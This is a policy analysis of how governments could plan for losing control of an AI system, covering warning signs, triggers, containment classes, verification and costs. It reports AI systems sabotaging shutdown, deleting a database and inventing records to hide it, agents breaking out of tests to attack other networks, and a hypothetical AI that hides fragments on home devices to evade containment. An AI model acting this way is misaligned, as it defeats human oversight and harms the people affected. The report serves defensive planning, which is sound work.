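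*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, the government's technical authority on advanced AI and the lead among agencies for AI risks, with enough money to do the job. AI companies would help the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) update its response playbooks, and both would join regular exercises. CNAS based the proposal on its finding that technical expertise was concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tried to catch up. It also doubted that companies would keep sharing information voluntarily as the costs to them grew.

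This plan has the advantage of using existing offices. It would work well if the incident developed slowly enough for CAISI's analysts to study the model and brief CISA. In a fast attack, the two agencies would need a shared team that already knew its job, but an "interagency lead" only coordinates. CAISI tests models before release, and nobody there has had to track a running system through other people's networks.

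Britain's AI Security Institute is richer and better established. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that the government would invest another £120 million in it. Its researchers work on protocols for keeping an uncooperative AI system under human control, which is closer to a responder's problem than most safety research, but responding is not their job. The government said in January 2025 that it intended to put the institute on a statutory footing, and peers were still proposing amendments to do so by the autumn of 2026.

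In Britain, the first call would probably go to the National Cyber Security Centre, which POST, Parliament's science research office, describes as leading the country's defence against cyber threats. The centre handled 429 incidents in the year to September 2025 and classed 204 of them, about four a week, as nationally significant, so it has experience but little spare capacity. On 12 October 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), the government said that the centre and the institute were working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous AI agents. CNAS proposed a similar pairing of cyber responders and AI specialists for the United States. The government's statement showed that the centre and the institute had not yet agreed on a method three months after the Hugging Face attack.

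Britain's science department, which proposed the cyber bill, no longer exists, and the culture department has taken the bill over, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*. Under the British lead-department model, a reorganisation like this can make it unclear which department is responsible for a risk, especially if the official list never assigned that risk to one.

A developer's own staff would carry out most shutdown orders, whatever governments do. They have the passwords and the records, and they know how their system normally behaves. OpenAI's slow shutdown in July shows the limits of relying on them alone. Staff also have an interest in believing that a problem with their own system is small.

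Outside evaluators could provide some independence. The three researchers from METR and Redwood Research produced the most revealing account of the Hugging Face attack, but they did so afterwards and because OpenAI gave them access. Three people couldn't have searched a national network during the attack. A government could keep such evaluators on call, with their employers' agreement, as the Energy Department does with its laboratory scientists. At present, responders would have to recruit them during the emergency.

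### New bodies and agreements since September

The American government has involved more organisations without giving them much more power. On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a White House accord with Trump. It calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what their models can do. El Cronista described it as voluntary and apparently without legal force. If the companies keep their word, outsiders may notice a dangerous model sooner, but the accord doesn't oblige anyone to switch it off.

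An executive order from June has a similar limit. According to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power to pull*, the order lets the government assess the national security risks of the most advanced systems before their public release. Officials would not yet have seen an AI system that escaped during internal testing.

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is a committee of senior officials, not a unit that could be deployed. The other members run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research office and the federal personnel office. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* noted that the government was not presenting it as a conventional regulator, and El Cronista found nothing that gave it a role in enforcing the accord.

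Clayton's group could still be important because it is examining the right question. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reported that the group would examine how companies report AI-related breaches and how the government could respond better using existing authorities. Its report is due within 120 days, or by around 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. As of December 2026, the group is still studying those authorities, which have not changed since the summer.

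The group's membership is a reason for caution, because none of its four named leaders comes from the Department of Homeland Security, which contains both FEMA and CISA. RAND's exercise also left the department out. Clayton brings in the intelligence agencies, and his office already has a role under PPD-41. But a group like this could produce a good plan for identifying a rogue AI and overlook who will keep hospitals supplied during the shutdown. It could easily correct this by inviting FEMA and CISA.

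The agreement with China meets a request that players made in all four of RAND's runs. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, Axios reported, with the next exchange due by November. A channel lets one government tell the other that an attack is not deliberate, which could prevent a war, but its usefulness depends on what each side can say with confidence. An American official would need to know that no one was using the agents as a weapon and be able to explain how Washington was stopping them, and would have to reach a company and get its help to do either.

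## What would a dedicated loss-of-control plan contain?

A plan for AI loss of control would have to settle in advance which warning signs to watch for, what triggers a response, who leads it, how to contain the system, how to confirm that the threat has gone, and how to recover. Gruetzemacher covers the later parts, from containment onwards, but leaves out detection and verification, which means noticing a loss of control and checking that the alarm is real. His framework therefore begins once officials know what they are facing, a point the players in RAND's exercise reached only after a week.

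### Warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology has adapted a method that American intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. Analysts first list indicators, which are things an adversary might do before an attack. They then look for indications, meaning evidence that one of those things is happening. For AI the institute proposes seven indicators:

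- **scheming**, or pursuing hidden goals while appearing to follow instructions;
- **manipulation** of vulnerable users, operators or other AI systems;
- **deception**, by false statements or by leaving out important facts;
- **self-preservation**, such as resisting shutdown or replacement;
- **unauthorised resource acquisition**, such as gaining access to networks or accounts without permission;
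- **goal misgeneralisation**, when a system has learned the wrong goal but this becomes apparent only in new situations;
- **drift**, a gradual loss of safe behaviour after release.

The institute found indications of all seven. In one set of experiments, for example, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The institute also cites the coding tool that wiped a production database. By the institute's account, the tool then invented more than 4,000 user records to hide the deletion and wrongly told users they couldn't restore the data.

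The institute's warning levels start at 0, which means nobody has observed any indicator. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers a consistent pattern of such incidents. The criteria for level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, and measurable harm, while level 5 means that controls have failed.

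These levels would work poorly as an alarm because they mix how common a behaviour is with how much damage it does. The institute links the database case to deception, self-preservation and scheming, which meets a criterion for level 4, yet Stix and colleagues would class the same event as only a deviation. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but did measurable harm, which suggests level 4. The scale is better suited to tracking AI systems in general over several years than to deciding whether an incident needs a minister's immediate attention.

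The Institute for Security and Technology also acknowledges that control could fail in a way nobody has foreseen, that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by level 4, and that there may be too little time between detecting a problem and containing it. Despite these limits, the seven indicators would be useful as a checklist of behaviour that developers should report.

### The trigger

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a trigger based on developers' safety claims rather than a list of events. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", a set of evidence-backed claims that the model does not pose unacceptable risks. Any event that weakened one of those claims would be an incident. For example, if a company had claimed that its agents could not get past a certain barrier,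 the first breach by an agent would be an incident even if it caused no damage.

The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, using a phone line or inbox that someone monitors day and night. The agency would coordinate containment if necessary, and could later investigate the cause and require every relevant developer to improve its precautions.

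Other dangerous industries already have similar reporting deadlines. American nuclear plants must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and laboratories must report the escape of an engineered organism within 24 hours. Airlines must report an accident immediately. These rules also cover near misses. In 2024, the operator of a Connecticut nuclear plant reported that a backup containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

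The deadlines for AI are mostly longer. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that New York's new AI law gives developers 72 hours. The EU code allows two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five after a serious cybersecurity breach.

Ortega limited his proposal to models already in public use, so it would have missed the OpenAI incidents of 2026, which began in internal tests. He notes that developers could also write these cases for internal use, and after those incidents that seems essential. His deadline also starts only on discovery, and OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover the Medicare breach. Developers would have an incentive to claim as little as possible, so he suggests that the agency could review each case before release.

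A definition this broad would produce many minor reports, and officials couldn't start an emergency response to each one. A plan could therefore set a higher threshold for containment, such as when a system keeps acting after its operator has tried to stop it, or has copies the operator can't reach. Responders could apply that test without knowing how much damage the system would eventually do.

### The lead agency

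Ortega wants one agency to receive reports and coordinate containment but doesn't say which. The United States now splits the lead in a cyber incident between the FBI and CISA, and Britain has assigned no department to loss of control of AI. A plan would have to name a lead agency and a deputy, and specify when they hand over to the head of government.

Whoever leads the response need not have the power to approve every measure. Gruetzemacher wants more severe measures to require approval from more senior people. For example, a data centre's duty manager might be able to isolate one building, while only a president or prime minister could order a national power cut.

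He also considers what should happen if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. They could have a standing instruction to shut it down unless they hear otherwise, so that an AI system couldn't block the response by cutting communications. But storms cut communications too, and the rule could turn a telephone failure into a national blackout. Limiting the instruction to steps that operators can quickly reverse would be safer.

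### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher recommends different kinds of containment for accidental and adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, no system is working against the responders. For example, trading agents might compete for money or electricity so fast that they exhaust the supply before anyone can intervene. Disconnecting the agents from each other should stop this.

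He therefore recommends preinstalled circuit breakers that act automatically and reset quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings exceed safe limits. For AI, a company could limit how many decisions its agents make without human approval, and a country could prepare to split its networks into separate parts. If the breaker fails or someone tampers with it, the system should stay disconnected.

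A rogue AI would adapt, and a quick reset would give it another chance. For these cases, Gruetzemacher wants officials to authorise a series of increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He takes this escalation ladder from nuclear strategy, where governments use it partly to signal resolve. Its main purpose here is to keep the response proportionate and ensure that the right person approves it.

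He argues that governments and companies could install circuit breakers now with fairly little political opposition, because they resemble safety devices that people already accept. Escalation would require national security officials to agree on who may order which measures.

In July 2026, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests too soon, days after agents had taken over a server. A rule against restarting the tests until someone had explained the agents' behaviour might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

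Gruetzemacher doesn't explain how responders would tell an accident from an adversary during the event, and he lists this among the framework's limitations. A plan could use the circuit breaker in both cases and require a person to approve the reset, though some false alarms would then last longer than necessary.

He also sorts events by how deeply the AI is embedded in infrastructure. This produces eight types of event, some of which need very different plans.

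| | Not deeply embedded | Deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| **Adversarial, limited ability** | A nuisance system that resists shutdown but is easy to contain | A swarm of simple agents that copy themselves across many devices |
| **Adversarial, high ability** | A system that has just escaped and has no backup computers yet | A sophisticated system that seeks power and has prepared for containment |
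| **Accidental, slow** | Weaker oversight, with a clear way to restore it | Years of growing dependence on AI |
| **Accidental, fast** | A chain of failures, like a sudden market crash | AI systems reinforcing each other's behaviour across several kinds of infrastructure |

Responders have their best opportunity to act soon after a system escapes, because it still depends on computers they can identify. They may have only a short time, which is a reason to prepare the first steps in particular detail. An emergency plan is poorly suited to a gradual increase in dependence on AI, because there is no sudden event for a circuit breaker to interrupt and no obvious day on which the emergency begins.

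### Three classes of measure

Gruetzemacher's containment measures target five things an AI system needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. Shutting down data centres would generally cause the least collateral damage, and shutting down power the most. He groups the measures into three classes.

| Class | Reach | Against an adversary | After an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
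| 0 | No more than about one facility | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it | Automatic off switches, isolated test environments, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying the system computing power, coordinating with other countries | Emergency shutdown orders, splitting national networks, limits on computing |
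| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders |

The step from class 0 to class 1 could be abrupt. Gruetzemacher thinks a system that has spread beyond one data centre would probably be in more than two or three, so officials might have to go from closing one building to restricting much of a country's network. Class 1 also assumes that authorities can reach the computers involved, but they could not reach a swarm running on home devices.

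Class 2 could deprive billions of people of medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher reserves it mainly for cases where humanity is about to lose power over its future. He wants extremely high confidence that the threat is real, although he concedes this may be hard to get quickly. An automatic circuit breaker would usually be a mistake at this level because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

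He proposes that officials move up a class when the damage roughly equals the harm that the measure itself would cause. If shutting down a group of data centres would cost $2 billion, officials would do it once the damage from the AI system reached about that amount. This rule keeps the response from doing more harm than the AI system. But if officials count only damage that has already happened, they will wait while the system spreads and miss the period when containment is easiest.

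A better rule would compare the cost of a measure with the damage it is likely to prevent. Let *C* be the cost of the measure, *L* the further damage the system would do if nobody stopped it, *p* the probability that the danger is real, and *s* the chance that the measure would work. Officials should then act if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose the data centre shutdown costs $2 billion and has a 50% chance of preventing $100 billion of damage. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the danger is more than 4% likely to be real. Now suppose a national power shutdown costs $500 billion and would prevent $2 trillion of damage if it worked. If it has a 50% chance of working, officials should order it only if they are more than 50% sure the danger is real. If it has a 20% chance, they should not order it even if they are certain of the danger, because the expected benefit is only $400 billion.

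These figures are invented, and real officials would also have to count deaths and consider cheaper alternatives. The rule is least helpful when the possible loss is human extinction, because even a tiny probability would seem to justify almost any shutdown. A plan would need a minimum standard of evidence for class 2 as well as an estimate of costs.

### The most extreme options

The chance of success matters most for measures meant to work globally. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three options that the United States might try alone and at short notice. He considered only a catastrophic threat from a system that had spread worldwide or was about to, and left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres.

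The first option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, producing an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. Buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them, and nobody can predict the overall effect without trying it. A global attack would require very many detonations, which other nuclear powers could mistake for a first strike. The attack might also cripple the power and communications that people needed to fight the AI, while the AI recovered from backups.

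The second is to shut down the internet. This can't be done from one central point, because thousands of organisations run the internet, with many alternative routes between them. Some disruptions would stop people from using websites but might not stop a capable AI system from communicating in other ways. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system, and responders would then have to remove it without using the internet.

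The third is to release specialised AI tools to compete with the rogue AI for computing power or to find and delete it. These would do less damage to infrastructure, and Vermeer thinks they are more likely to work, but they are still speculative. A tool with enough freedom to defeat a rogue AI might itself be hard to control. The tool would have the advantage of legitimate access to whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power.

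Vermeer suggests that responders might combine the options, with the pulse as an absolute last resort, but doubts that even a combination would be enough. If he is right, a plan that relied on class 2 measures would give a government false confidence. He considers only what a country could do without other countries' help, and concludes that coordination before a crisis could make better options available. A dedicated plan should therefore put more effort into agreements with cloud companies and foreign governments than into global weapons.

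Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and draws on it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. He also leaves international coordination out of his framework, although he acknowledges that one country could hardly manage a large incident alone.

### Confirming that the threat is gone

Responders would have to decide when to reconnect without being able to prove that every copy was gone. Gruetzemacher imagines a rogue AI that stores pieces of itself on many household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that the authorities are relaxing their controls, the program reassembles the system. He admits that an AI spread out this way would run very slowly, but it would restart knowing what had failed the first time.

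He suggests that data centres restart in a "safe mode", with limited functions, while technicians check them. He also thinks Vermeer's hunting tools would be more useful at this stage than during initial containment, because they don't immediately cut off anything the AI needs.

A government could also keep part of the containment in place indefinitely, for example by restoring power but leaving networks disconnected. Or it could replace the affected computers and network equipment. Replacement would give nearly complete confidence, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would choose it unless the damage had been close to existential.

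No test can settle the question, so the plan should state in advance what evidence is good enough and who may accept the remaining risk. Engineers could reconnect one part of the network at a time and watch for renewed activity. They should also cancel any passwords and keys the system could have taken, since leftover keys let a second group of OpenAI agents back in.

### Recovery

After a major shutdown, a country would have to recover from both the AI system's actions and the government's measures. Gruetzemacher would restore government, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains first. He would judge recovery by more than its speed, because a response that restored electricity but left emergency powers permanently in a few hands would still be a failure.

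Preparing for the shutdown would make recovery easier and could also change the earlier decision about whether to contain the system. In the national power shutdown example, suppose stocks of food, medicine and fuel halved the cost to $250 billion. With a 50% chance of success, the shutdown would then be worthwhile at a 25% probability of danger instead of 50%. Gruetzemacher makes the same argument without figures. He adds that a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, but this assumes that the system weighs its chances of success.

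Recovery should also include an investigation. Ortega points out that American regulators changed the rules for every nuclear plant after individual accidents. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant led to new fire safety rules in 1980, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the regulator stationed inspectors permanently at every plant. He wants regulators to have a similar power over AI developers, so that one company's failure would lead to improvements at all of them.

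### An annex on the nuclear model

These parts don't have to form a free-standing plan. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Nuclear Radiological Incident Annex* (2023) has a base document that applies to every nuclear or radiological incident, and three more specific parts that cover suspected or actual attacks, accidents, and incidents abroad. An earlier edition, the US Government's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operations Plan* (2016), had the same structure and was meant to supplement the general federal plans without duplicating them.

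One annex can cover very different events. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary, *Nuclear Radiological Incident Annex*, lists dirty bombs, improvised nuclear weapons, reactor accidents, lost radioactive sources and transport accidents. The United States also has annexes for other unusual hazards, including biological incidents and space weather, according to Domestic Preparedness.

A base document with separate parts for different scenarios would suit AI well. The base document would contain the steps to take before anyone knew the cause of an incident, such as preserving records and calling the leading developers. The other parts would cover adversarial systems, accidents, and systems running in other countries. Investigators could move from one part to another as they learned more, without changing the command structure.

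A loss-of-control plan could also follow FEMA's model for bringing experts into the response to a nuclear or radiological incident. FEMA's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Task Force* describes a group of specialists from several agencies who meet in FEMA's national coordination centre. They help other officials understand the incident, support planning and advise senior leaders. An AI version could include staff from CISA, CAISI and the developers, but someone would first have to arrange for the developers to release their staff.

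The table shows how a loss-of-control annex might divide the work. It is an illustration, not an official draft.

| Part of the plan | Inherited from general plans | Added or changed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | Operations centres that receive reports and alert other agencies | A list of worrying behaviour, and a duty on developers to report it within 24 hours |
| Trigger | Emergency declarations based mainly on damage | A trigger based on the system's behaviour, before serious damage occurs |
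| Leadership | Incident command and FEMA's coordination of aid | A named lead for stopping the system, and an approval level for each class of measure |
| Expert advice | A national centre where specialists can meet | A task force of AI and cybersecurity experts |
| Containment | Contacts at power, telecoms and transport companies | Agreements with cloud companies, and lists of the essential services in each data centre |
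| Communication | Backup radios and public warnings | Ways to verify who is speaking |
| Confirmation | Procedures for closing an incident | A standard of evidence for reconnecting, and checks for stolen keys |
| Recovery | Food, fuel, shelter and repair crews | Permission to delay repairs that could restart the system |

The middle column lists most of the people and supplies, and the right-hand column lists most of the new decisions. An annex to the base plan therefore looks cheaper than a separate plan and about as capable, as long as it can override the base plan where the two conflict, for example over when to restore services.

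The weakness of the nuclear model for this purpose is that its annex belongs to the federal plans for response and recovery, which deal mainly with damage. The FBI and other specialists search for a nuclear device under separate arrangements. To cover both the damage and its source, an AI annex in the same place would also have to include the cyber responders who stop the source.

### China's emergency system and two American instructions

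China has already put AI into its general emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that require monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI providers. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follow the four phases that China uses for other emergencies: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

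Zhang and colleagues consider this a good foundation but think it does too little to prevent catastrophes. Existing Chinese rules mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits to test its models for dangerous abilities and to take specified precautions if a model crosses a threshold. These policies would fit into the first two phases.

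This would give officials earlier warning but add little to the plan for stopping a system that had already escaped. Zhang and colleagues compare their aim to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. In June 2026, their proposal was still a recommendation. Chinese companies, including 17 in December 2024, had made related voluntary commitments.

In the United States, the AI Action Plan instructs agencies to adapt existing cyber playbooks for AI, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires a separate annex for catastrophes. A revised cyber playbook would reach the technicians who isolate systems and close security holes, but it would need a warning against restoring service too soon. The annex would be a natural place to plan for food, medicine and government during a long shutdown. Neither document would be enough alone, because technicians may hesitate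 to cut off a city that has no supplies, and stockpiling supplies would not stop an AI system. Responders can use these instructions only once agencies have turned them into procedures and practised them.

China's approach recognises AI emergencies alongside other kinds, while the American instructions could split responsibility for them between cyber specialists and disaster managers. That split would matter less if both groups responded to the same trigger and knew which of them could delay a repair.

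### Planning decisions instead of events

A detailed plan could prepare a government for the wrong event, as Britain's influenza plan did before Covid-19. The risk is greater for AI because the technology changes quickly and nobody has experienced a real loss of control. A plan written in 2024 might have assumed that a single model would escape from a single company, which would have been poor preparation for the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face together.

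Planners could reduce this risk by specifying decisions instead of events. An instruction to shut down a particular cloud region if a particular company's model escapes will soon be out of date. A plan would be more useful if it settled who may isolate any data centre, on what evidence and for how long, and who must first warn the hospitals that use it. Those answers would apply to many different systems. Ortega treats the trigger similarly, defining an incident by whether a safety claim still holds, not by how it failed.

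However, a government can commit to the wrong decision in advance, as British planners did when they ruled out containing a pandemic. Officials planning for AI loss of control might similarly assume that developers will cooperate, that officials can reach the computers, or that cutting a network will slow the system down. They should write these assumptions beside the decisions that depend on them and say what to do if any prove false.

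Officials could then test the same short plan against different cases, such as a newly escaped system in one data centre, a swarm on home computers, and an accidental collapse in financial markets. If the plan worked only for the first, they would know it was a plan for only one scenario.

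## When is a dedicated plan worth its cost?

A dedicated plan for AI loss of control would cost money for as long as a government kept it, because the government would have to pay specialists, hold exercises and keep contact lists up to date. Whether the plan is worth the cost depends on how likely loss of control is, how much damage it would do, and how much of that damage the plan would prevent beyond what general preparations already do.

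### A simple cost model

The yearly benefit of a dedicated plan is

*p* × *L* × (1 − *c* × *g*) × *s* × *q*.

The values below are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them for a rogue AI. Here *p* is the chance of the event in a given year, whereas in the rule for ordering a shutdown it was the chance that a suspected danger is real.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
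| *p* | Probability of a major loss of control in one year | 0.1% |
| *L* | Loss if it happens and nobody has prepared | $5 trillion |
| *c* | How far general measures apply to this event | 0.4 |
| *g* | Share of the loss that general measures remove where they apply | 2% |
| *s* | Share of the remaining loss that the plan removes if it fits the event | 10% |
| *q* | Chance that the event resembles the plan | 0.5 |

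The expected loss is $5 billion a year. General preparedness removes 0.8% of it, or $40 million, which leaves $4.96 billion. A dedicated plan that fitted the event would remove a tenth of the remaining loss, but it has only a 50% chance of fitting, so its expected benefit is about $248 million a year. If the plan costs $50 million a year, it breaks even when the yearly probability of the event is about 0.02%, or one event in 5,000 years.

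The $40 million understates the value of general preparedness, because the same shelters and generators also work in floods and epidemics. If other disasters cost the country $100 billion a year and general measures also removed 2% of that, they would save another $2 billion a year. Giving them up to pay for an AI plan would not be sensible.

In practice, planners usually have to decide how to spend the next $50 million. If spending it on general preparedness cut ordinary disaster losses by a further 0.3%, it would save $300 million and be a better use of the money than the AI plan. If it cut them by only 0.1%, the AI plan would be the better choice. A country with neglected flood defences might reasonably repair those first.

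In this model, better general preparedness only slightly weakens the case for a dedicated plan. If general measures removed 20% of the loss from a rogue AI instead of 0.8%, the plan would still be worth $200 million a year. General measures would have to remove 80% of the loss before a $50 million plan stopped paying for itself. Someone who thinks general plans are enough therefore needs another argument, such as that the event is far less likely than assumed here, that the money would be better spent elsewhere, or that a dedicated plan would achieve very little.

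### How well the plan works and how well it fits

The next table keeps the other values the same and varies *s* and *q*. It shows the yearly benefit in millions of dollars.

| Share of loss removed (*s*) | 10% chance that the plan fits | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 25 | 45 |
| 10% | 50 | 248 | 446 |
| 30% | 149 | 744 | 1,339 |

A $50 million plan is worthwhile only if *s* × *q* is more than about 1%. No case in the top row meets this condition, and a plan that removes 10% of the loss and has a one-in-ten chance of fitting the event only just breaks even.

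Britain's influenza plan was poorly suited to the pandemic that arrived. Planners can make an AI plan more likely to fit by settling decisions that would apply to many AI systems, though the plan may then remove less of the loss. A very detailed plan that would remove 30% of the loss if it fit, but had a 10% chance of fitting, would be worth $149 million, while a looser plan that would remove 10% and had a 50% chance of fitting would be worth $248 million.

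The value of *s* depends heavily on when responders could act. Vermeer's doubts about global countermeasures suggest it is near zero once a system has spread around the world, but it could be much higher while a system still depends on one company's computers. It should also count only what the dedicated plan adds, so isolating a data centre doesn't count if a general cyber team would have done it anyway.

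The break-even probability also depends on the size of the loss. The least costly scenario in Apollo's review involved a $30 billion loss, and a $50 million plan that helped only with events of that size would break even if their yearly probability were about 3.4%. Smaller events are probably more frequent, but very large ones provide most of the justification for a $50 million plan. A $10 million annex that worked equally well would break even at a yearly probability of 0.004% for a $5 trillion loss, which is a good reason to try an annex first.

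The formula also omits the harm a plan could do by causing a mistaken shutdown. If the plan added a 1% yearly chance of needlessly shutting down data centres at a cost of $2 billion, officials should subtract $20 million from its yearly benefit.

### An attacker that responds to defences

So far *s* has been a fixed number, as it might be for a storm. But a rogue AI could react to the plan and make it less effective. Researchers have studied the same problem in terrorism using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will choose.

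*Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models a defender who divides money between protection from terrorism and from natural disasters. Unlike a natural disaster, the attacker responds to the defender, choosing how hard to attack by weighing the value of the damage against the effort required. More effort makes damage more likely and more defence makes it less likely, both with diminishing returns.

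In one of their examples, an attack that meets effort *a* and defence *d* succeeds with probability *a* / [10(*a* + *d* + 1)]. Each unit of effort costs the attacker 1, and success is worth 500. The attacker does best by choosing

*a* = √[50(*d* + 1)] − *d* − 1,

or no effort at all if this is negative. The table works out three levels of defence from these formulas.

| Defence | Attacker's effort | Probability of damage | Probability if effort had stayed at 6.1 |
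|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 11.5 | 12.5 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 49 | 0 | 0% | 1.1% |

At the middle level of defence, the attacker doubles the effort to compensate, so the defender cuts the probability of damage by only 42% instead of the expected 62%. At the highest level, an attack is no longer worthwhile and the attacker gives up, so the defence works better than expected. If a rogue AI responded like the attacker at the middle level, a plan expected to remove 10% of the loss would remove about 7%, and its benefit would fall from $248 million to about $170 million.

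Zhuang and Bier also found that the defender generally does at least as well by investing first and letting the attacker see the defences. Visible defences can deter an attack on a worthwhile target altogether, which never happens if neither side knows what the other has done.

Their third main result supports general preparedness. An attacker with many possible targets can switch to less protected ones, so hardening a large number of them against attack becomes poor value, and all-hazards measures and protection from natural disasters become relatively more attractive. For this reason, they thought the Department of Homeland Security's strong emphasis on terrorism might have been a mistake. They made an exception for measures that protect every target at once, such as intelligence and border security. A team that could find and stop a rogue AI would be more like those measures than like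 a fence around one power station.

Zhuang and Bier left all-hazards protection to later work. In *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards*, Hausken, Bier and Zhuang (2009) modeled a defender who can buy protection against disasters only, terrorism only, or both. When joint protection is cheap enough, the defender buys nothing else. As its price rises, the defender adds whichever separate form is the better value. Once joint protection costs more than the two separate forms together, the defender stops buying it. For example, if a unit of protection cost $3 for disasters and $4 for terrorism, the defender would not buy joint protection at more than $7 a unit.

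This result fits the idea of a base plan with an annex. Backup radios and fuel are cheap and help in many kinds of emergency, so they belong in the base plan. A method for finding every copy of an AI system has little use in a flood, and adding it to every county's general preparations would cost far more than keeping one specialist team, so it belongs in the annex.

Hausken and colleagues also varied who moves first. A side whose costs are low enough compared with its opponent's prefers to move first, and deters the opponent entirely. This could put defenders at a disadvantage, because a rogue AI's costs might be very low, since it could copy itself easily and run on stolen computers. In Zhuang and Bier's example, if the attacker's cost of effort fell to a tenth, the defence needed for complete deterrence would rise from 49 to 499.

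A rogue AI also departs from these models in other ways. Zhuang and Bier assumed that each side knows what the other wants and that the attacker values damage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and investigators learned this only afterwards. Making damage harder to cause may not deter a system that causes it as a side effect. Accidental loss of control doesn't fit neatly into the model as either an attack or a natural disaster, because nothing is choosing to attack but the AI systems still react to what people do.

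Zhuang and Bier also left out efforts to catch an attacker during an attack, because they were interested in long-term investments, but much of a loss-of-control plan concerns this kind of real-time response. They intended their model to provide qualitative insight, not to set budgets, and for AI even the advice to publicise defences needs care. A government could safely announce its food stocks, but it should be more cautious about publishing the order in which it would disconnect networks.

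### The case for general resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should prepare for AI mainly by making society more resilient, by which they mean better able to deal with harm. They want policies that would still help, or at least do no damage, if the assumptions behind them proved wrong. Hardening critical infrastructure meets this test because it protects against criminals, hostile states and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions.

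They call catastrophe from such AI systems a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and further research could show this. In their view, a company would not give an AI system control over important decisions until it had behaved well in less important ones. The incidents of 2026 weaken this argument, because OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' systems while still being tested. But the incidents did little damage, so they are only weak evidence about catastrophes.

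Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They pointed out that people dealt with early internet worms by fixing software faster and paying researchers to report flaws, without restricting access to computers. They are wary of government action that restricts people before any harm occurs, burdens those not directly responsible for it, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They were writing mainly about people who misuse AI. Their concern about restrictions before any harm occurs would not apply to an order to stop a system that is already attacking hospitals. A shutdown power that Congress had debated in advance would also bypass less of the normal lawmaking process than one that a president improvised.

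Jackson reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which are bound to happen in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other. He imagines four futures, from one in which AI accidents are small and rare to one in which their costs far exceed AI's benefits. Resilience helps in all four and matters most in the worst. In his example, a country that adopts advanced AI later but has 5% lower accident costs eventually overtakes its rival. All four futures stop short of global catastrophe, so he doesn't claim that resilience would be enough if one happened.

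Some of Jackson's proposals are broader than ordinary disaster preparation. He wants infrastructure operators to keep manual methods that work without AI, and data centres to be able to isolate one customer's system without cutting off other customers. He notes that a power cut caused by AI might look like one caused by a thunderstorm but would need a different repair. A government that adopted his resilience proposals would already have some of the tools in a dedicated plan.

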